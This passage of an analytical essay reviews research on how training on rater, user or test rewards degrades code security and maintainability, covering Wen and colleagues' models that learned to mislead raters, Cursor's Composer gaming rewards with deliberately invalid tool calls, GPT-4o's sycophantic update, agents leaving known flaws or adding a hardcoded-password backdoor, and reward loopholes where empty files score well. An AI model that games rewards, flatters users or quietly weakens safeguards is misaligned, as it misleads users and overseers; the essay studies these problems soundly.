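A little algebra shows where the extra approval for programs came from. Let $F$ be the share of all programs that are wrong but approved, and $M$ the share that are correct but rejected. Then

$$\text{error rate} = F + M, \qquad \text{approval} = \text{correctness} + F - M$$

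The error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, $F$ would have risen by half their sum, about 14 points, and $M$ would hardly have changed. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to incorrect programs.

Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes on the programs written after training than on those written before. They hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. With only ten raters, the statistical evidence is thin, and the result only just passes the usual 5% significance threshold.

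The payment scheme may have affected the verdicts too. A rater earned 9 dollars for a correct verdict given with full confidence, 1 dollar for a wrong one, and 2 dollars for answering "unsure". Someone with no idea would expect 5 dollars from a confident guess. The scheme probably led to some rash approvals, but it was the same for both sets of programs, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

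Before training, a wrong program typically failed a rater's first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater ran. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first, and they were harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests. Training had produced more programs like the script that imports twenty tidy rows and crashes on a missing date.

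The raters were looking for errors and earned money for finding them, so the experiment concerns how well people detect errors, not how much weight they give them. Training left the model about as good at programming as before but made people worse at judging its programs. The result resembles what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which the reward depended on the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and raters approved wrong programs far less often than after training on the two easy tests. So the damage came from using the easy tests in place of the full set, not from reinforcement learning in general.

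After training, the model's incorrect programs had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job. Readability got worse even though the stand-in ignored it, whereas the security of the login pages stayed the same when raters gave it zero weight. This may be because adding special cases is an easy way to pass simple tests. The result is limited as evidence about maintainability, because Wen and colleagues report it only for incorrect programs and contest solutions don't need to be maintained.

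The training for programs used a stand-in for raters' verdicts instead of the verdicts themselves. Wen and colleagues justify this by the stand-in's correlation with raters' verdicts, which was 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement). Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63, and true correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49. The stand-in therefore predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater would. But a reward model trained on real verdicts would also respond to comments, style and length, and could learn to recognise some faults by reading the code. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on checks as shallow as a rater's will learn to pass a rater's checks, but weaker evidence about preference feedback as companies collect it, especially since the model was tiny by current standards.

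### A dispute about missing text

Later work casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. When they reran it, their trained models picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

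Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut each one to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they couldn't check an answer against it. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right but not to be right.

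Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the whole story to both models. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs casts doubt on this. When they cut the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference. They also didn't repeat the human judgements, so their results don't show how convincing people would find the remaining wrong answers.

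In a reply on the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that training software commonly cuts off long texts. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper mentions neither of these choices, although it describes its training as standard practice. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another posting of the critique, points out that later papers have cited the result as a naturally occurring case.

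The critics seem right that the question-answering figures are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the text they need. The flaw is less of a problem for latent qualities, because a reward model that can't check an answer against the story is in much the same position as a rater who can't judge the database query. The important difference is that a coding model can write the safe query, whereas the question-answering model usually couldn't find the right answer. A closer test, which neither team reports, would give the whole story to the model being trained and withhold it only from the reward model.

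The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have pushed the model towards dense programs, which would explain some of the loss of readability. But they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect, and they didn't retrain the programming model to check.

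They also accept the general point that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They think this has already happened in real products, though with feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

### Training on what users do next

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the people who use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs benchmarks to catch anything that got worse, and releases the new version. Like preference feedback, this method rewards approval, though it isn't preference feedback in the strict sense because users don't choose between two outputs.

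The company measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. With the new version of Composer, edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or any margin of error. If, for example, 80% of edits had persisted before and the gain is relative, the new rate would be about 82%.

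Cursor has disclosed an example of reward hacking by its model Composer. Composer often has to call tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and the training system originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

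The other case looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

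Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will complain. That seems right for faults that users notice or the company already measures. Cursor was tracking how often Composer made edits, so it could see the rate drop. If Composer had begun to write unsafe database queries more often, neither complaints nor the editing rate would have changed much.

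They also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Users want secure login pages, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and what a user does in that hour mostly reflects whether the page works.

Measuring a hidden quality directly can also lead to reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to satisfy a measure of complexity. Wen and colleagues' model had the opposite fault: it wrote too few helper functions. A developer who tried to fix that with a complexity score might end up with too many.

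### What a kept edit can reveal

Cursor also tracks a "Keep Rate", which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the share of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the software around its models. It also has a language model read the user's replies to judge whether the user was satisfied. Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and a user pasting in an error report as a strong sign that it failed. Jackson and colleagues report persistence as a result of training but don't list every signal in Composer's reward, so it isn't clear how much persistence itself contributes to that reward.

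A user's decision to keep an edit should be better evidence of robustness than a rater's vote, because users run the code on their own data. If a spreadsheet script crashes that same afternoon because a date is missing, the user will probably complain or have the agent rewrite it. But if the first file with a missing date arrives a month later, the script may already have counted as a success.

Persistence is a mixed signal for maintainability. Someone who keeps building on confusing code may rewrite it within days, which rightly lowers the Keep Rate. But people also change code because their plans have changed, and well-organised code makes this easier. In the shop software example, persistence would eventually favour the better version, because when the tax rate changes, the programmer edits one line of the tidy version and twelve lines of the version with fourteen copies. But by then a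 year has passed, and Composer has gone through hundreds of training cycles.

The training signal is weakest for security, because the insecure login page works and the user moves on. The flaw affects persistence only if somebody notices the query and replaces it. Suppose one user in twenty does so, and a page earns 1 point if the user keeps it and nothing otherwise. The secure page then averages 1 point and the insecure page 0.95. Under the RLHF formula, with $\beta$ at 0.5, a model that wrote the secure page 60% of the time before training would write it only slightly more often afterwards, about 62% of the time.

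A visible nuisance could easily outweigh it. Suppose the secure page also sends a code to the user's phone, and one user in five replaces the page to avoid this step. The page then averages 0.8 points, and its share falls from 60% to about 53%. Cursor's training method may differ from this formula, so the exact figures don't matter much, but the comparison shows how a larger number of impatient users can outweigh a few careful ones.

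The number of careful users may also be shrinking. *The Pulse*, the Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, reports from Cursor's data that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some of these developers may still review the code later, though the newsletter concludes that they no longer check it. Cursor also reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January, and that the typical set of changes submitted for review has more than doubled in size. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

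An edit that nobody reads stays in the code by default, so it counts toward the Keep Rate even though nobody approved it. A rising rate could therefore mean either that the code has improved or that people have stopped reading the edits.

Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users might then return only every few hours and judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This should help with faults that appear when the parts of a program first run together, but a few more hours would rarely expose a security flaw.

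### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This is the best-documented case of a company releasing a worse model because users approved of it.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour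 agreeable answers.

If this account is right, adding an approval signal can make a hidden quality less common even if the signal doesn't penalize it. Suppose an existing reward scores a secure login page 2 points above an insecure one, and $\beta$ is 1. A model that wrote the secure page 60% of the time before training would write it about 92% of the time afterward. Suppose the developers then add user ratings that don't depend on security, and halve the weight of the old reward to make room for them. The secure page's lead shrinks to 1 point, and the same model would end up writing it about 80% of the time.

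Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests look at thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how people use the product. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

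Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for *The New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In the Khaleej Times reprint, four employees describe how engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested them on users. One, called HH inside the company, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

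The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If the investigation is correct, the experts detected the problem, but the company gave their judgement too little weight.

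The users' mistake is harder to classify. They could read every word of a flattering answer, so in one sense they saw everything and simply liked it. But a single agreeable answer doesn't show whether the model would have agreed with the opposite opinion too. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant would have to submit a terrible plan as well to find out whether the model praises bad plans too. Users probably both missed the problem and gave it too little weight, and the thumbs ratings can't separate the two.

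OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. A security flaw would probably take longer to notice. Users can recognise absurd flattery once they have seen enough of it, and they can show each other examples. Even if a million login pages were insecure, their owners would have no examples to share until the attacks began.

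Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to announcing known limitations, even for minor updates.

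Most of these changes would also help with security, because they let a specialist's judgement override users' votes. Weighting long-term satisfaction heavily, as promised in its first account, would help less, because most owners of insecure pages would have no complaint.

### Finding the cause

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the only one of the three that can establish a cause. They trained the same small model on the two easy tests and on the full set, so the difference in how often raters were fooled can be attributed to the reward. The companies' reports involve real users and much larger models, but they don't isolate the effect of any one influence. OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs ratings, a comparison that would have shown how much the ratings mattered.

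Cursor's A/B test is stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. If the company assigned users to the two versions at random, the new version probably caused more edits to persist. The test can't show why they persisted, or whether the code had changed in ways users didn't notice. A company also has reasons to publish gains and to describe problems it has already fixed.

Cursor could test the effect on security fairly directly by training two copies of Composer from the same starting point, one with rewards from users and one without, giving both the same requests for login pages, and checking the resulting code for flaws. For the last step it could use Security Reviewer, a bot it released in September 2026 that finds and fixes security problems in a codebase (Lalkaka, *Bots for the last mile*). Simply running such a tool on code from successive versions of Composer would show whether security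 had drifted while the edits persisted more often. Jackson and colleagues report no comparison of this kind.

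## Security and maintainability of code written by current AI agents

Outsiders usually can't compare a commercial model before and after it trained on users' reactions, but they can test the code that the finished model writes. Researchers who do this keep finding code that works but is insecure or hard to change. Preference feedback would lead to such code if raters couldn't see these flaws, but other parts of a model's training or the way people phrase their requests could also cause them.

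### Features that people once wrote insecurely

Many of these studies concern "vibe coding", in which someone describes the software they want, an AI agent writes it, and hardly anyone reads the code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from real Python projects. In each case, a person had written the feature with a security flaw that the project later fixed.

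To make a task, Zhao and colleagues start from the version of the project just before the repair. An AI agent deletes the insecure feature and writes a request that describes what the feature should do but not how to make it secure. The agent under test then has to write the feature again. The projects average 236,000 lines of code.

The tests come from the projects' own developers. The functional tests predate the repair and check whether the feature works, while the security tests were added with the repair and check for the flaw. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old insecure code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote any that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution.

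With the agent program SWE-agent and the model Claude 4 Sonnet, 57.0% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure. Nearly four in five working solutions therefore had a security flaw. In one of them, the agent rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a toolkit for building websites. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version replied immediately. A rater who logged in would see nothing wrong, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames exist.

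These figures don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. The original programmers would score 100% for function and 0% for security, because Zhao and colleagues chose features where a person had made a security mistake. For the same reason, flaws are probably less common in code written for ordinary requests.

Newer models do better than Claude 4 Sonnet, which dates from 2025. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tracks agents on an extended version of SusVibes. By September 2026, the best secure score had reached 37.4%, according to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives a similar figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

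| Agent and model | Published | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 14 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |

Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. It tells the agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them that the old code had a flaw.

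The repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs therefore removes solutions that it concludes a model remembered. This lowers Fable 5.1's secure score from 41.3% to 37.4% and that of the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, from 46.4% to 32.4%. Without this correction, Opus 5 would still be ahead.

The software around the model affects the score too. Compagna's earlier *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6% with Claude Code, partly because of timeouts, and 29% with Cursor's agent.

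Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure. Haynes points out that a company would have to review all 156 to find the secure ones. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, while running the model on the whole benchmark cost $672. Paying raters to check agents' code thoroughly for security would be similarly expensive.

### How the gap has changed

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed the gap through successive versions of the same models. They tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short programming tasks in five languages, with 100 solutions per task. They used the models without agent software, and the requests never mentioned security. They define the gap as

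$$\text{gap} = P(\text{works}) - P(\text{works and is secure})$$

which is the share of all solutions that work but have a flaw. The table shows how it changed between the oldest and newest flagship model they tested in each family.

| Family | Oldest model | Newest model | Change in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 | M3 | −5.6 |
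| Qwen | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 |

Every change except Google's is statistically significant. The newest models in every family also write working, secure code more often than the oldest. But the gap remains in every family, ranging from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

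Google's newer model produces working, secure solutions much more often than its older one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions worked 69% of the time, and about 38% of them both worked and were secure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, those figures were 94% and about 66%. The gap between the two figures only narrowed from about 31 points to 28, but the share of working solutions with a security flaw fell from about 45% to 30%.

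The tasks are older than most of the models, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen them in training, but that wouldn't explain the flaws that persist. The most persistent is log injection, where a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. Nearly all working solutions had this flaw, across every model family and version.

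Newer models also sometimes lose a protection that older ones had. When a task involved searching text for a user's pattern, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing text. This makes the search more flexible, which a rater might well prefer, but it also lets an attacker write a pattern that takes extremely long to run.

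### Copies that pass every test

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to maintainability in *Needle in the Repo* (2026). They wrote 21 small C++ projects and asked models to change them. Each project has hidden functional tests and a hidden structural check for one good practice, such as reusing existing code. The researchers tested 23 configurations, each a model used either directly or through agent software.

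In one project, the models had to write a function that adds two numbers. The first request concerned ordinary whole numbers, the next added two kinds of decimal number, and the last added very large whole numbers. Most configurations pasted in another copy of the function for each type, like this:

`int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }`

`float add(float a, float b) { return a + b; }`

The copies pass every functional test, but they duplicate code, like the shop software with its fourteen copies of the tax rate, on a smaller scale. C++ allows a single general definition that covers all four types and any added later. The structural check requires that single definition, and 17 of the 23 configurations failed the check while passing the tests, according to the paper's text (one of its tables gives 13).

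On average, the configurations passed both the tests and the structural check in 36.2% of the projects, and the best two reached 57.1%. The average was 53.5% for projects that involved a single change and 20.6% for those in which each request built on the code from the one before. Models did better through agent software (45.0%) than when used directly (28.2%). They did worst at keeping parts of a program from depending on each other unnecessarily, with a pass rate of 4.3%.

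Most of the failures were visible, since 244 of the 308 failed attempts gave wrong results or didn't compile. The other 64 passed all the functional tests but failed the structural check. They make up 27% of the 239 attempts that passed the functional tests. According to the counts in the text, three projects account for 48 of those 64 cases, so the overall rate depends heavily on which projects Zhu and colleagues included.

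Some of the failures may also never cause trouble later. Four one-line copies of addition, for example, add little burden. Some checks search the code for particular text and could reject a good solution written in an unexpected form, although Zhu and colleagues tested each check on good and bad solutions. They present the suite as a way to diagnose specific weaknesses, not as a general measure of maintainability. Borg and colleagues timed developers extending AI-assisted code and found no significant slowdown. *Needle in the Repo* shows that models often break design rules, but nobody has timed how much these particular violations slow down later work. The models it tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also now have several successors.

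### Risks that agents mention and leave in place

Vibe coding often means having an agent build a whole program, which feature requests in existing projects don't cover. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. They used AI auditors to look for flaws in 200 that were live on the internet, and counted a flaw only if two of the researchers agreed that an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 91% of the 200 applications had at least one.

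Deng and colleagues didn't audit comparable applications by human programmers, so the 91% doesn't show whether AI does worse. They also read the code, its comments and its history to find out how the flaws arose. They attributed 55.5% of the flaws to security rules that the user hadn't mentioned, such as checking on the server whether a visitor may see a page. They attributed another 14.7% to designs meant for a quick demonstration. One application "encrypted" its users' access tokens with Base64, which anyone can reverse, and its code included a comment that this was for a demo.

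Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws had first appeared and had an agent repeat the work. They ran each situation three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The ordinary condition used a mid-sized model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short request like one a beginner would write.

| Condition | Flaw came back (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary condition | 25.7 |
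| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0 |
| Agent has extra written guidance on security | 11.9 |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9 |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8 |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2 |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5 |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7 |

Asking for production-ready code, without naming any flaw, more than halved the rate. More surprisingly, detailed instructions increased it. Deng and colleagues conclude from the agents' records that the agents followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security.

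The flaw came back in 434 runs, and in 90 of them (20.7%) the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk but didn't fix it, much like a rater who knows that a page is insecure and votes for it anyway. The agent often left a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead. The other 344 runs are harder to interpret, since an agent can have relevant knowledge without writing it down.

In 22% of the combinations of situation and condition, the flaw came back in some of the three identical runs but not all, so the model was able to write the secure version in those cases. A rater comparing a secure attempt with a flawed one could in principle teach the model to write secure code more often, but only if they noticed the difference.

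### What could cause the gap

Models may write insecure code because raters don't reward security, but there are at least three other possible explanations. Models may learn insecure habits from the code they first train on, people may not ask for security, or the rewards in later training may come from unit tests (automatic checks that small parts of a program give the right results) instead of raters. Several of these causes probably operate at once.

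Suppose first that the reward depends only on whether a program works. Under the RLHF formula, training then multiplies the probability of every working program by the same factor, so the share of working programs that are secure stays the same. If half of a model's programs work and 40% of those are secure, then 20% of all its programs are both working and secure, which leaves a gap of 30 points between the two shares. If training raises the share that work to 90%, the share that are both working and secure rises to 36%, and the gap nearly doubles to 54 points even though working programs are as likely to be secure as before.

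The calculation is the same whether the reward comes from raters who overlook security or from tests that don't check it. A wide gap is therefore not evidence for one cause over the other, or evidence that either made the code worse.

In the data from Santos de Moura and colleagues, the gap narrowed while the share of working code rose, so working code must have become more secure, perhaps because of better data, deliberate training on security, or more capable models. This counts against the idea that modern training makes code less secure overall, though preference feedback might still have slowed the improvement.

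If insecure habits come from the original training data, they should already be present before any feedback, and models from different companies should share them, because the companies use much of the same public code. Melo and colleagues found signs of such habits in models without preference training, though the length of the fixed versions makes their result harder to interpret. Log injection fits the second prediction, since it appears in every model family. But the other causes also predict this shared flaw, because raters at every company would probably not notice when code fails to strip line breaks from a log, and few unit tests would check for it.

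Differences between programming languages give somewhat better support. A program that checks a signed login token should accept only the signing method it expects. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of working solutions in Go failed to do this, compared with 4% in Python. The usual Python library does not read a token until the programmer names a method, so nearly all the working Python code in a model's training data contains the secure step. It's hard to see why raters would care about this step in Python and not in Go. However, the Python program won't run without the step, so a reward for working code would also teach a model to include it.

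If the main problem is that people don't ask for security, then asking should close most of the gap. Deng and colleagues removed more than half of the recurring flaws by asking for production-ready code. In SusVibes, the standard instructions already included a general reminder about security, yet only 11.8% of solutions were both working and secure. When Zhao and colleagues also told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, that share rose only to 15.1%. When they had the agent choose the likely flaws from a list, it rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Some of the code became secure, but other code that had been both working and secure stopped working.

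These results suggest that leaving security out of a request explains some flaws but not most of the hard ones. They also don't rule out preference feedback as a cause, because a model's response to such a request depends on its training. If raters prefer programs that do exactly what they asked for, a model may learn to leave out protections that nobody requested.

Rewards from unit tests should improve the qualities the tests cover, but they won't reliably improve others. Haynes gives an example from Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on blockchains. When Vyper copied a list onto itself, it recorded the new length before copying the contents, which could let a program write outside the list. The fix copies the contents first. Both versions pass every functional test, so a reward based on those tests would be the same for both.

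Zhao and colleagues' comparison of two Google models also fits this pattern. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.1% of SusVibes tasks, compared with 18.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four tested models could solve, only 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over three agent programs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current training for reasoning improves function more than security. That's plausible, but they didn't observe Google's training, and feedback from raters who test whether a program runs would have the same effect.

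Unit tests could even reward the removal of a safeguard. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 of the 1,186 flaws they examined to fixes that removed an error by weakening a protection. In one case, an agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. The fix would pass a test that only checks whether the user can log in, and it would also satisfy an impatient user.

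Missing knowledge could also explain insecure code, but the evidence for this is weak. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 307 tasks that came with both functional and security tests. Among models used directly, even the best passed every test on fewer than 15% of the tasks in any language. The paper examined ten failures involving unsafe input, and in nine of them the program contained a protection that did not stop the actual attack. A model might learn to write such partial protections from raters who see a check and assume it works, but any programmer in a hurry might write them too.

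Patir and colleagues also compared some models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a text-predicting model to follow requests. The tuning didn't reliably increase the share of code that was both correct and secure. This is the closest these studies come to a before-and-after test of feedback, but instruction tuning often combines preference feedback with example answers and other rewards. Patir and colleagues also couldn't make the comparison for two model families, which produced no usable programs before tuning.

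Raters notice layout, waiting times and extra steps, which unit tests mostly don't measure. Researchers could use this difference to distinguish the effects of preference feedback from those of unit tests. If preference feedback is an important cause, models should tend to drop protections that annoy users, such as a code sent to the user's phone, and keep those that users never notice. If unit tests are the main cause, models should keep both kinds about equally often, as long as neither makes a test fail. None of these benchmarks separates the two kinds.

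Even that comparison would only be a clue, because a benchmark measures the combined effect of all of a model's training. Suppose two models each write a secure login page 40% of the time. One did so 60% of the time before preference feedback, and its rate fell because raters disliked an extra step. The other started at 40% and stayed there because raters ignored security. Both get the same score, although preference feedback made only the first model's code less secure.

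Comparing successive versions of a model doesn't isolate the effect of preference feedback, since companies change the data, model size and rewards at the same time. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open why some newer models lose protections that older ones had. Isolating the effect would require comparing copies of one model, as Cursor could with Composer, including a copy trained on unit tests instead of votes. Success in training a model with a reward for security wouldn't show that raters were to blame, because that reward could make code more secure whatever had caused the flaws.

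## Adding automatic checks to the reward

If raters don't notice insecure code, developers can have a program look for it and add the result to the reward. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, write the combined reward as

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{func}} + \beta R_{\text{sec}}$$

Here $R_{\text{func}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the program works. $R_{\text{sec}}$ also runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a verifier finds security faults. A verifier is any automatic check, such as a test suite, a static analyser or a trained vulnerability detector. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the drift penalty in RLHF, which happens to use the same letter.)

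Suppose the secure login page passes nine of ten functional tests because its "remember me" box doesn't work, and the vulnerable page passes all ten. If the two weights add up to 1, the secure page scores $0.9(1-\beta) + \beta$ and the vulnerable page scores $1-\beta$. The secure page scores higher when $\beta$ is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The table compares this sum with two other ways of combining the checks.

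| Program | Sum, β = 0.05 | Sum, β = 0.4 | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but vulnerable | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure, passes 9 of 10 tests | 0.905 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Complete and secure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty file | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is a sum, security can make up for missing functions. When $\beta$ is 0.4, a secure page that passes only four of the ten tests scores 0.64 and beats the complete but vulnerable page. When $\beta$ is above 0.5, even an empty file beats the vulnerable page, because an empty file contains no faults.

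An empty file can also get a higher reward than real attempts at a lower $\beta$ if the model is weak. Suppose the model's real attempts pass 30% of the tests on average, and half of the attempts are secure. At a $\beta$ of 0.4, their average reward is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.38$, slightly less than the 0.40 for an empty file.

Multiplying the two scores removes this loophole, since a program that does nothing gets no reward however clean it is. But a program with a security score of zero also gets no reward, so a model that always writes vulnerable code gets no credit for making it work better. A gate is stricter still, because it gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test and the verifier finds no fault. The nearly finished secure page gets 0, the same as an empty file, and a model whose programs never pass the gate gets no reward to learn from.

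### Leaving one of the checks out

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with two checks, a fault detector and unit tests, both together and separately. The detector follows user input through the program and reports a fault if the input can reach the database without being made safe. The unit tests measure whether the program works. One of their test sets, SafeSQL, has 85 database tasks where the danger is SQL injection. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded.

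| Reward | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Unit tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Detector only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Both | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

Training on unit tests alone made the model much better at writing working queries but almost eliminated secure ones. This is strong evidence that rewarding only visible functionality can make a hidden quality worse. A rater who checks only that a page works would give similar feedback.

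The size of the drop is surprising, because a parameterized query has no visible drawback and should have stayed about as common under the RLHF formula. Something about these tasks may have made pasted-in text an easier way to get the right answer, though Yao and colleagues don't explain the drop. It seems unlikely to be chance, because the two smaller models also fell below 10%. The damage evidently depends a lot on the task, since on a second set of tasks, covering many kinds of flaw, the largest model's share of secure programs fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%.

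The opposite mistake is to reward quality alone. In early experiments on another dataset, this taught the model to write empty programs or only comments, which scored perfectly. In the later runs, the damage depended on the model's size. On maintainability tasks, the smallest model's share of working programs fell from 19.7% to 4.4% while its quality score reached 99.8%. The largest model's share fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

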